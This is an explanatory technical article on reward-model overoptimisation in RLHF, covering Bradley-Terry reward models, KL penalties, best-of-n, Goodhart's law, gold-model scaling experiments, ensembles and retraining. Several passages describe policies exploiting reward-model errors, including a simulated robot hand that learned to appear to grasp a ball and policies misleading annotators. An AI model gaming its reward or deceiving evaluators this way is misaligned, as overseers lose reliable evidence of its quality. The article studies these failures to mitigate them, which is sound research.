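# Keeping learned reward models in distribution during RL fine-tuning: KL penalties, reward-model ensembles and retraining

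## How a reward model is trained and then optimised against

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's preferences between answers. Developers use it for qualities that are hard to write down as a rule, such as helpfulness, tone or the clarity of a summary. People compare pairs of answers, and a neural network called the reward model learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and is now one of several stages in post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant.

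The weak point is that a network replaces people. A reward model learns from a limited collection of responses, and there is little reason to trust its scores on very different ones. Reinforcement learning changes how the language model writes, so the reward model soon has to score text unlike its training data, and a high score stops being good evidence of a good answer. Three families of methods modify the same basic pipeline to try to limit the damage: penalties that keep the language model near its starting point, ensembles of reward models whose disagreement lowers the score, and further training of the reward model as the language model changes.

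### From comparisons to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the pipeline into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. The first step is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses. Much later work builds on *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an OpenAI study that started from GPT-3 models and fine-tuned them with two passes over human-written demonstrations.

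The language model being trained is called the policy. For any prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible responses. The policy starts as the supervised fine-tuned model, and developers usually keep a copy of that model as the reference policy so they can measure how far training has moved the policy from it.

To collect preferences, developers sample two responses to the same prompt and ask an annotator, either a person or another AI system, which is better. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) notes that AI annotators cut the cost considerably but have biases of their own, including a preference for their own writing and a sensitivity to the order of the two responses.

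A comparison yields a winner and no number, whereas reinforcement learning needs a number. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, supplies the link. Give every response a score r. The probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B then depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

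Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model's weights to fit these probabilities to the annotators' choices as closely as possible. The loss for one pair is −log P(winner preferred to loser), using the natural logarithm. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, and the update widens the gap slightly. If the annotator chose B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and the update narrows the gap, with a gradient nearly three times as large. The loss depends only on the gap between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it, and a single score has no meaning by itself. Gao and colleagues therefore shifted each reward model's scores after training so that the starting policy's average score was zero.

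The reward model is normally a language model too, with an added output that produces one number. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a small one, with 0.6 billion parameters, and a dataset of only 1,130 human-annotated examples, a tenth of which the researchers held back for evaluation. Gao and colleagues found that their reward models did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, but they used GPT-3-era models and a very broad range of prompts. A newer model on a narrow task may well need fewer.

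### Training the policy while the reward model stays frozen

In the third step, the reward model's weights are fixed. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the finished text, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. No person has to score the responses, which is the economic reason for having a reward model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open Chinese model, reports a batch size of 512 prompts with eight responses each for its human-preference tasks, or 4,096 texts to score before the next round of updates.

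Two algorithms recur in the experiments. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict the reward, reinforces responses that score above the prediction, and limits how far one update can move the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) omits this network and compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. With either algorithm, developers commonly subtract from the reward a KL penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy.

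Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a policy q and a reference policy p, it is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over responses y drawn from q. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%. After some training, the policy writes A 90% of the time. The divergence is then 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats. If the policy always wrote A, the divergence would be log 2, or 0.69 nats, the maximum in this example. If the reference policy had written A only 1% of the time, a policy that always wrote A would have a divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats. The measure is therefore most sensitive to responses that the policy now writes often and the reference policy almost never wrote. It is also not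 symmetric, since swapping the two distributions in the 90% case gives 0.51 nats instead of 0.37.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling optimises against a reward model without training the policy. It draws n responses to the same prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application of RLHF to language models, used this method on summaries from a supervised model and described the result as a mildly optimised policy.

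Choosing the highest-scoring of n responses changes no weights, but the chosen responses follow a different distribution from the starting policy's. The KL divergence of this distribution from the starting policy is usually given as log n − (n−1)/n. The formula comes from ranking all the responses the policy might write by score and giving each a percentile u between 0 and 1. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on that scale, while the best of n draws lands at u with density n × u^(n−1), which is higher towards the top. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the places where the best draw lands. The logarithm is log n + (n−1) × log u, and the second term averages −(n−1)/n.

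The formula gives 0.19 nats for n = 2, 1.8 for n = 16 and about 5.9 for n = 1,000. The value grows so slowly with n that Gao and colleagues, who went up to 60,000 responses per prompt, reached only about 10 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula log n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound on the KL divergence between best-of-n and the base policy. Researchers had treated it as exact for years. The paper's counterexample has two equally likely responses, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad one only if all n draws are bad, which happens with probability 1/2^n. The true divergence therefore cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, for any n, while the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n. The formula overestimates the divergence here because its derivation assumes that reward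 percentiles vary continuously, and this example has only two possible responses.

The error is small when each response is so improbable that the n draws rarely include the same one twice. This is usually true of long free-form answers but not of one-word answers. The overoptimisation experiments mostly use longer text, so their best-of-n curves are probably not far off, but the divergence of 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 is strictly an upper bound.

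Best-of-n suits research well because it needs no training run, so there is no learning rate or other training setting to get wrong. In a product, though, it uses a lot of compute. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compares the two methods for image generators, where reinforcement learning takes a large amount of compute once and best-of-16 takes about 16 times the usual compute for every prompt. On those figures, 1,000 GPU-hours of training saved as much compute as it used after about 134,000 prompts.

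### A large model in place of the human judge

To find out when a reward model's scores stop tracking quality, researchers have to measure quality separately and repeatedly as the policy changes. This is slow and expensive with human judges. Policies often differ only slightly in quality, so each measurement takes many labels, and fitting a curve takes many measurements.

Gao and colleagues got round the problem by replacing human labellers with a reward model. They used a 6-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained for its instruction-following model InstructGPT, and defined its score as the truth. The policy wrote pairs of responses, and this "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs by marking whichever response it scored higher. The team set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.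 They then optimised against a proxy, by PPO or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model to measure whether the responses had actually improved. Overoptimisation means optimising past the point where a higher proxy score still brings a higher gold score.

This design makes labels nearly free. It also removes annotator noise, because the gold model always gives the same input the same label. Researchers can vary the proxy's size, its data or the penalty one at a time and rerun the whole experiment. Most controlled comparisons between methods depend on this design.

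The drawback of using a gold model is that it leaves out human error. Real annotators disagree, get tired, and sometimes choose an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. A policy that learns to mislead annotators in this way is exploiting errors in the labels, which an experiment that defines the labels as truth cannot detect. They also warn that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another. Where a proxy and its gold model make the same error, the policy can exploit it without lowering its gold score. Both gaps suggest that gold-model experiments are better at ranking remedies than at showing how much harm a deployed system would suffer.

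Later studies have varied the judge. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) used a gold reward model for most of its runs, then repeated the training with feedback from GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model. Using a second judge guards against a result that holds for only one gold model, though neither judge is human.

### Where learned reward models stand in 2026

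Developers now use other sources of reward alongside scalar Bradley-Terry reward models. For mathematics and code, they often use rule-based checks that compare the final answer with a known solution or run the program against tests, an approach usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. These checks have no training distribution that the policy's outputs could leave, but they cover only what can be written as a rule.

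For open-ended tasks, many developers use language-model judges, which read a response and write an evaluation of it. The judge often works from a rubric, which breaks quality into explicit criteria. The language model assesses the response against each criterion, and the training code combines the results into one number (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026). The reward therefore depends heavily on how good the judge is.

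DeepSeek made the sharpest break with the older method by dropping scalar reward models from its post-training entirely (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). It uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, the policy network itself acts as a rubric-guided judge, and reinforcement learning trains it both to judge and to write. The process still uses some human annotation, though the company says it needs very little.

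Other developers have kept the learned score as one part of the reward. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on another large Chinese model, describes a combination of rules, scalar reward models and generative judges. According to the report, rules are precise but narrow, while scalar reward models train efficiently and give low-variance signals but are easier for the policy to exploit through superficial patterns. Generative judges are harder to exploit this way, but their scores are noisier. Scalar models also remain a standard tool in research. For example, *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) used a public one with 8 billion parameters as a baseline reward, alongside a rubric judge built on GPT-4o-mini.

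A judge that reasons in words can also be a learned reward model. *Step 3.5 Flash* uses a judge that reasons before comparing a response with a fixed reference answer. It trains this judge on preference pairs, with much the same loss as a scalar reward model, and converts the judge's confidence into a Bradley-Terry win rate, which the policy receives as reward. Such a judge also has a training distribution, and a policy can move out of it.

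It is hard to tell how widely each kind is used. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the production systems with rubric-like criteria, but notes that developers often document these practices only partly.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes training a policy against a judge that writes out its verdict. The judge scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, a test for reward models, against 87.3 for a judge with 235 billion parameters, but the developers had not validated it against the preferences of Indian users. It received only the policy's final answers, not its hidden reasoning, and the length of that reasoning drifted during training. When the developers rewarded the shortest reasoning, its average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's score for the answers kept improving.

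## Why a frozen reward model's errors grow during training

A reward model can be right on average about responses like its training data and still overrate most of what a trained policy writes, for two separate reasons. First, optimisation favours responses whose scores are too high, even when every response resembles the training data. Second, optimisation leads to responses unlike the training data, where the reward model has to extrapolate and may be badly wrong.

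Both are forms of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call selection on error "regressional" and failed extrapolation "extremal". A method that reduces one may do little about the other.

### Selection on error

We can write a response's score as P = V + E, where V is its true quality and E is the reward model's error, each measured from its average. We assume that V and E are independent and normally distributed.

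To find the expected quality at a given score, look for the number s that makes V − sP uncorrelated with P. The covariance of V with P is Var(V), because E is independent of V. The variance of P is Var(V) + Var(E). The covariance of V − sP with P is therefore Var(V) − s × (Var(V) + Var(E)), which is zero when

s = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E))

Uncorrelated variables of this kind are independent, so V − sP averages zero at every score, and a response with score P has expected quality sP. If quality and error have equal variances, s is 1/2, so a response that scores 2 above average has an expected quality 1 above average, and the other 1 is expected error. If the error has three times the variance of quality, the same response has an expected quality only 0.5 above average.

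*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) connects this ratio to accuracy, the share of response pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. Under its formula, equal variances correspond to 75% accuracy on random pairs, and 90% accuracy corresponds to a ratio of about 0.9.

The overestimate grows with the strength of selection. If quality and error each have a variance of 1, the highest-scoring of 16 responses has an average score of 2.5 and an average quality of 1.25. For the highest-scoring of 1,000, the averages are 4.6 and 2.3. The overestimate nearly doubles, although the reward model is the same and every response still comes from the starting policy.

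In this model, though, more optimisation never lowers quality; it only improves it by less than the score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as apparently the easiest form to beat, since Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. Here the correction multiplies every score by s. This removes the overestimate of quality but leaves the ranking unchanged, so best-of-n would still pick the same response. A correction changes the choice only if it discounts some responses more than others, which requires knowing where the reward model is least reliable.

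The formula also depends heavily on the distribution of the errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error and finds only a very weak effect when the error is normally distributed. But if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a higher score goes with lower quality among the highest-scoring cases.

A cruder example gives a similar result. Suppose the reward model scores 999 in 1,000 responses perfectly and adds 10 points to the other one, regardless of its quality. In best-of-100, the samples usually contain no such response, and the selected response has an average quality of about 2.3. In best-of-1,000, the samples contain at least one 63% of the time, and one of these then always has the highest score, so average quality drops to about 1.4.

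Gao and colleagues found that the gold score eventually fell as the proxy score rose. They note that normally distributed, independent error cannot be the only cause, and they expect that extrapolation is mainly responsible. That is probably right for reinforcement learning, which can move the policy far from its starting point. But rare, large errors can also lower quality without extrapolation, so a falling gold score is not enough to identify the cause.

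### Extrapolation beyond the training data

*Embedded Agency* compares the regressional form to interpolation and the extremal form to extrapolation. Gao and colleagues illustrate extrapolation with answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to reward length, and optimisation keeps lengthening answers after length has stopped helping. They had seen this in other experiments based on InstructGPT, where optimised policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

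As an invented example, suppose an answer of L hundred words has a true quality of 2L − 0.25L², which peaks at 4 when the answer is 400 words long and falls back to zero at 800. The reward model can represent only a straight line, and its training data contain only answers of 100 to 200 words. At 150 words, true quality is 2.44 and the curve's slope is 1.25, so a line fitted there gives a score of 1.25L + 0.56. Subtracting the true quality leaves an error of 0.25(L − 1.5)².

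| Length in words | True quality | Reward model's score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 0 |
| 200 | 3.00 | 3.06 | 0.06 |
| 400 | 4.00 | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| 600 | 3.00 | 8.06 | 5.06 |
| 800 | 0 | 10.56 | 10.56 |

A test on held-out data would not reveal that the reward model ranks every pair of responses above 400 words in the wrong order. The held-out responses are between 100 and 200 words long, where quality and score both rise with length, so the model ranks every pair correctly.

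Training moves towards the large errors because the score is the sum of quality and error, so an increase in either raises the reward. The score rises by 1.25 per 100 words at every length. At 150 words, all of that increase comes from quality, but by 400 words quality has stopped rising and the increase comes entirely from error. At 600 words, quality falls by 1 per 100 words while error grows by 2.25, so the policy's reward still rises by 1.25.

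The line also overrates very short answers, by 0.25 at 50 words. This does no harm because those answers still score low, so training moves the policy away from them. Training also makes overrated responses more common and good but underrated ones rarer, so even if positive and negative errors cancel out in a test set, they do not in the policy's later responses.

A more flexible reward model might not fix this. A model with a squared term could represent the quality curve exactly, but within the training range the curve differs from the line by at most 0.06, and modest noise in the annotators' choices would hide the difference. Manheim and Garrabrant call this case "model insufficiency" and distinguish it from a "change in regime", where the relationship itself is different beyond some point. One of their examples is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was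 built for. No amount of data from below that speed can reveal the fault.

Length is the simplest feature that can mislead in this way. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes the same process for other features, such as an authoritative tone or particular formatting.

### Evidence from measured errors

Wen and colleagues tested how well a reward model's ordinary accuracy predicts the outcome of optimisation. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, randomly flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. They optimised against each proxy without a KL penalty and compared the gain in gold score with the gain from optimising against the gold model directly.

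More accurate proxies tended to give better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, which moves the policy further. But proxies of similar accuracy could give policies of different quality. Under best-of-n, the gold score hardly declined with one gold model but declined for almost every proxy with another. Some of these results differed greatly from what independent normal noise predicts, and the researchers suspect that other Goodhart effects contributed.

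The most informative test pairs for best-of-n compared a middling response with a poor one, while those for PPO compared a high-quality response with a middling one. This fits the idea that a reward model most needs to be accurate on the kinds of responses the policy will produce after optimisation. Test pairs written by the model about to be optimised were not consistently more informative than pairs from other models, which may be because they only show how the policy writes before training.

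Errors do not always grow during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes training a policy with 1.7 billion parameters against a judge that outputs a calibrated probability that an answer is correct. The researchers compared the rewards for all 25,600 answers in a run with an answer key the judge never saw. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, and longer answers earned no extra reward.

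This is good evidence that a reward can stay accurate while a policy changes, but the test was fairly easy. The run was short, and the answers were either right or wrong. In 57% of the groups of eight answers, every answer was right or every answer was wrong, so the policy could learn almost nothing from those groups. A longer run on open-ended questions would be a much harder test of the judge.

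### The best fit changes with the policy

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama) describes overoptimisation as covariate shift under misspecification. Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the rule linking them to labels stays the same. Here, the policy writes different pairs of responses as training proceeds, but an annotator would judge any given pair the same way throughout. Misspecification means that no setting of the reward model's weights reproduces human preferences exactly, so fitting the model means trading accuracy on some pairs for accuracy on others.

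They compare two settings of the reward model's weights, one with the lowest expected loss on pairs from the starting policy and the other with the lowest expected loss on pairs from the current policy. On the current policy's pairs, the first setting cannot do better than the second, and it usually does worse after the first policy update. Collecting more comparisons from the starting policy brings the reward model closer to the first setting, but training now needs the second. Because the policy's updates depend on the reward model, they are generally wrong too. Even with unlimited comparisons and unlimited reinforcement learning, the process may never reach the best policy.

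The length example works the same way. The best straight-line fit has a slope of 1.25 for answers of about 150 words, 0 for answers of about 400 words, and −1 for answers of about 600 words. A million more comparisons between answers of 100 to 200 words would only make the estimate of the 1.25 slope more precise.

Ackermann and colleagues show the effect in a problem simple enough to plot. It has one prompt, and a "response" is a point in a square that runs from −1.5 to 1.5 in each direction. The true reward depends on the point's distance from a circle of radius 0.7, plus a wave in each direction, which gives the reward surface many peaks and dips. The starting policy picks points from a normal distribution around the centre. The reward model is a network with one hidden layer of four units, which is far too small to reproduce the surface.

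The team measured the reward model's accuracy as the share of pairs from the current policy that it ranked in the same order as the true reward. Accuracy was high for the starting policy and fell quickly as PPO changed the policy. The true reward rose at first, then declined. When the team refitted the reward model with more weight on the old comparisons most relevant to the current policy, it became more accurate near that policy. After three rounds, the policy was close to the optimum.

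The reward model in this example is deliberately misspecified because its network is so small, so the example demonstrates the mechanism but gives little evidence of how large the effect is in practice. With unlimited data, a reward model that could represent human preferences exactly would be right everywhere, because a language model gives every possible response some probability. Real reward models have up to billions of parameters, and it is unclear how much their capacity limits them.

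Finite data cause similar errors. A response that the starting policy produces once in a billion attempts will almost certainly be missing from 100,000 comparisons, so its score depends on how the network happens to generalise from other responses. This may well be the more serious problem for large reward models, and more varied comparisons would help.

### When a small training error is enough

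Regret, the usual measure of a policy's failure, is the gap between the quality the policy achieves and the best it could have achieved. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) analyses regret when the reward model's error has a known bound. According to Ackermann and colleagues' summary, a reward model with a small error on its training distribution can still produce a policy with large regret under distribution shift.

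A reward model with a small average error can still lead to large regret. Suppose quality and score both run from 0 to 1, and the reward model is exact except on one worthless response, which it scores 1. The starting policy writes this response once in 10,000 times, so the mean squared error on its responses is 1/10,000. With no KL penalty, the highest-scoring policy may write the worthless response every time. If the best other response has a quality of 0.9, the regret is then 0.9.

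Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a condition under which a small training error does limit the damage. For the responses that a policy writes, they prove that

|average score − average quality| ≤ C × √(mean squared error on the training distribution)

The coverage coefficient C measures how far the policy's responses have moved from the reward model's training data. Each prompt-response pair has a ratio, which is its probability under the policy's distribution divided by its probability under the training distribution. C is the square root of the average squared ratio over the training distribution. It equals 1 when the two distributions match, and it grows as the policy concentrates on responses that were rare in training. The proof rewrites the policy's average error as an average over the training distribution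 weighted by these ratios, then applies the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality.

In the example of the worthless response, the ratio is 10,000 for that response and zero for all others, so C is 100. The square root of the mean squared error is 0.01. Their product, 1, equals the policy's error, so no tighter bound could hold in general.

For best-of-n, the density n × u^(n−1) gives C = n/√(2n − 1), which is 2.9 for n = 16 and 22 for n = 1,000. At n = 1,000, with normally distributed errors of variance 1, the bound is 22 and the actual average error is 2.3. In the example where one response in 1,000 receives 10 extra points, the bound is 7.1 and the actual average error is 6.3. The bound is therefore very loose for ordinary noise but close to the actual error when errors are rare, large and can be found by selection.

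If the trained policy has the highest average score available, its regret is at most the sum of the reward model's errors on that policy and on the best policy. A small training error therefore guarantees low regret when C is modest for both policies.

Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of a factor for prompts and a factor for responses. Even an unchanged policy can be out of distribution if its users' prompts differ from those in the preference data. Their full bound adds a sampling error, which shrinks as developers evaluate more prompts and responses, and an error from clipping the KL penalty. More evaluation does not reduce the reward-shift term. Developers can reduce it by fitting the reward model better or by collecting comparisons of responses closer to those the policy now generates, although the paper gives no rule for how many comparisons to collect.

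The bound is more useful as an explanation than as a safety check. Its training error term is the distance from true quality, which pairwise comparisons do not directly measure. C can also be very large for long responses, because the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens.

### Which cause each family of methods can address

A KL penalty mainly addresses extrapolation, by keeping the policy near responses similar to the reward model's training data. It also limits how strongly training can select for errors. It does not correct any scores, and it can hold back real improvement. In the length example, a penalty strong enough to keep answers at 200 words would hold the error at 0.06, but quality would stay at 3 when it could have reached 4. C can also be large when the KL divergence is small, because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio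 while C depends on the ratio's square, so a few very large ratios affect C much more.

Ensembles can reduce selection on error directly. Averaging four reward models with independent errors cuts the error variance to a quarter. If true reward and error started with equal variance, s rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and a response that scores 2 above average has an expected true reward 1.6 above average instead of 1. However, reward models trained on the same comparisons share some errors, which averaging does not remove.

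An ensemble helps against extrapolation errors only if its members disagree about unfamiliar responses. For example, four straight lines fitted to plenty of data on answers of 100 to 200 words would all have a slope of about 1.25. They would agree closely about an 800-word answer but all be wrong by more than 10 points.

Retraining on fresh comparisons addresses extrapolation most directly, because the new training data comes from the answers the policy now writes. A line refitted to answers of about 400 words would be flat, so longer answers would earn no extra reward. Selection on error remains, because the new reward model has its own errors and the next round of training selects for them. Gao and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their fitted curves, assuming for simplicity that each round behaves like the last. In their analysis, repeated rounds reduce only the part of the loss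 they attribute mainly to extrapolation and leave the loss from selection on error unchanged. Wang and colleagues warn that over repeated rounds the policy and the reward model can converge on shared blind spots, and that retraining then makes those errors more stable.

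## How true quality rises and then falls as the policy moves away

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reported an early version of this curve, measured with human judges. OpenAI researchers used PPO to train a range of policies against an early reward model, each with a different KL penalty. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries of Reddit posts with the posters' own summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the reward model predicted ever more wins while the labellers' preference for the summaries fell, and eventually higher predictions went with worse summaries.

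Three policies trained against this reward model with penalty coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 ended at KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats from the supervised model. The team's final policy of the same size, trained against a later reward model, ended at 18 nats, and labellers preferred its summaries to the originals 61% of the time. A policy at 250 nats wrote summaries such as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Most of the published samples from that policy follow one template, with somebody stubbornly doing something, then three question marks and a misspelt plea for help. They still convey the rough gist of each post.

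Newer kinds of reward produce the same curve. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a policy trained on medical questions with a rubric-based reward and tested on a different health benchmark. Its gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

### Two fitted laws

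Gao and colleagues made the most detailed early measurements of this curve in their gold-model experiments. In the main experiments, they used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters and no KL penalty. They shifted the gold scores so that the starting policy's average was 0, and scaled them to have a variance of 1.

They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For small changes in a policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like a distance. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

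best-of-n: R(d) = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model, its data and the optimization method. In the best-of-n law, a is the initial slope, and b sets how quickly the gains shrink and turn into losses. If b were zero, the gold score would keep rising in a straight line. Gao and colleagues attribute the b term mostly to extrapolation, and the gap between a and the slope of the proxy score to selecting outputs partly for the reward model's errors.

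The peak is where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at

d = a/(2b)

and its height is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b × log d − b. Setting this to zero gives log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

Putting this value back into the law gives a height of b × d.

With invented coefficients of a = 0.6 and b = 0.12 for best-of-n, the average gold score peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to about 1,400 responses per prompt. The score there is 0.75 standard deviations above the starting policy's. With invented coefficients of a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 for reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(2) ≈ 7.4, or about 55 nats, with a gold score of 0.74.

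| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 25 | 5 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 55 | 7.4 | – | 0.74 |
| 100 | 10 | – | 0.70 |
| 225 | 15 | – | 0.44 |
| 400 | 20 | – | 0.01 |

Under the best-of-n law, the gain falls to zero at twice the peak distance, or four times the peak divergence, while under the reinforcement learning law it does so at 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the peak divergence. Quality therefore falls more slowly under reinforcement learning. The top of that curve is also broad, and in the table any stopping point between 25 and 100 nats keeps at least 94% of the maximum.

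The location of the reinforcement learning peak is very sensitive to the constants because it depends exponentially on a/b. If b were 0.09 instead of 0.1, the peak would move from 55 nats to 106 and its height would rise from 0.74 to 0.93. The same 10% cut would move the best-of-n peak only from 6.25 nats to 7.7. A developer who estimated b from the early part of a training run could therefore be far off about where to stop, although the curve is broad near its peak, so the error would reduce true quality less.

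### How far the laws can be trusted

Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n law before they had data beyond n = 1,000. When they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000, the formula predicted the new gold scores well.

For reinforcement learning, the team fitted the constants to the low-divergence part of each run and extrapolated to the rest. This is a weaker test because they had already seen the full runs when they chose the formula. The formula also cannot hold at the start of training, because log d goes to minus infinity as d approaches zero, which makes the initial slope infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but that version extrapolated substantially worse. Using a power of d instead of the logarithm required a third constant, and the best-fitting power was so small that the curve was close to the logarithmic one.

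Neither formula fit the proxy scores well. The proxy scores grew roughly in proportion to d, but the fitted curves consistently underestimated them at higher divergences. The gap between proxy and gold scores is therefore harder to predict than the gold score.

### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Larger reward models gave higher peaks. With the policy and the 90,000 training comparisons held constant, both best-of-n constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same a, which sets the linear term, for every reward model. Only b, which sets the term that eventually brings the gold score down, fell as the reward model grew.

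More comparisons also raised the gold score, though the constants followed a less regular pattern. Gao and colleagues checked whether the reward models below the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons had been trained for too few steps. Repeating the same data barely helped. Random guessing gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693, and the loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Larger reward models did not need noticeably less data to pass the threshold, but this contradicted other results inside OpenAI, and they warn that it may be specific to their setup.

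They also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less. Both peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, even though a more capable policy might be expected to find the reward model's errors sooner. The comparison covers only two sizes, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

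More recently, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied the effect of model size in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* by training policies to write stories. Their gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. The proxies were judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that picked the better of two stories by the current policy, some immediately and others after reasoning. The policies, which had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, learned from these choices over repeated rounds of preference training. The researchers converted the gold model's comparisons into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

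Increasing the judge's size helped even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With judges that answered immediately, a 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak rating of 1,488 when trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,549 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. On the usual Elo scale, the policy trained with the largest judge would win about 79% of comparisons against the one trained with the smallest.

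The effect of policy size depended on the judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that answered at once, larger policies reached higher ratings. When a judge of the same size reasoned first, the largest policy still reached the highest peak, but its ratings began to fall much earlier. Training lasted about 460 steps. The two smallest policies peaked near the end, the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130. This qualifies Gao and colleagues' finding but doesn't directly contradict it, because they located the peak by divergence and Raychev and colleagues by training step. A developer who reuses a stopping step from a smaller model could train a larger one well past its peak.

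The judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs, but the judges that answered immediately trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not explain the result. In a separate comparison of checkpoints from one reasoning judge, a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. Accuracy on fixed pairs is therefore a poor guide to the peak true quality a policy will reach.

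These ratings depend heavily on the gold model. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best-rated checkpoint began with the same line, much as the overoptimised Reddit summaries shared a template. When a different judge with 235 billion parameters compared outputs from two of the settings, the policies trained by judges that answered immediately won only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to even to confirm their advantage.

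### Why KL divergence does not compare methods

In the table above, best-of-n has lost its whole gain at 25 nats, while reinforcement learning is still improving. The constants are invented, but the pattern matches what Gao and colleagues measured. In their experiments, true quality peaked at a much larger KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n, and it also took much more divergence to decline from that peak.

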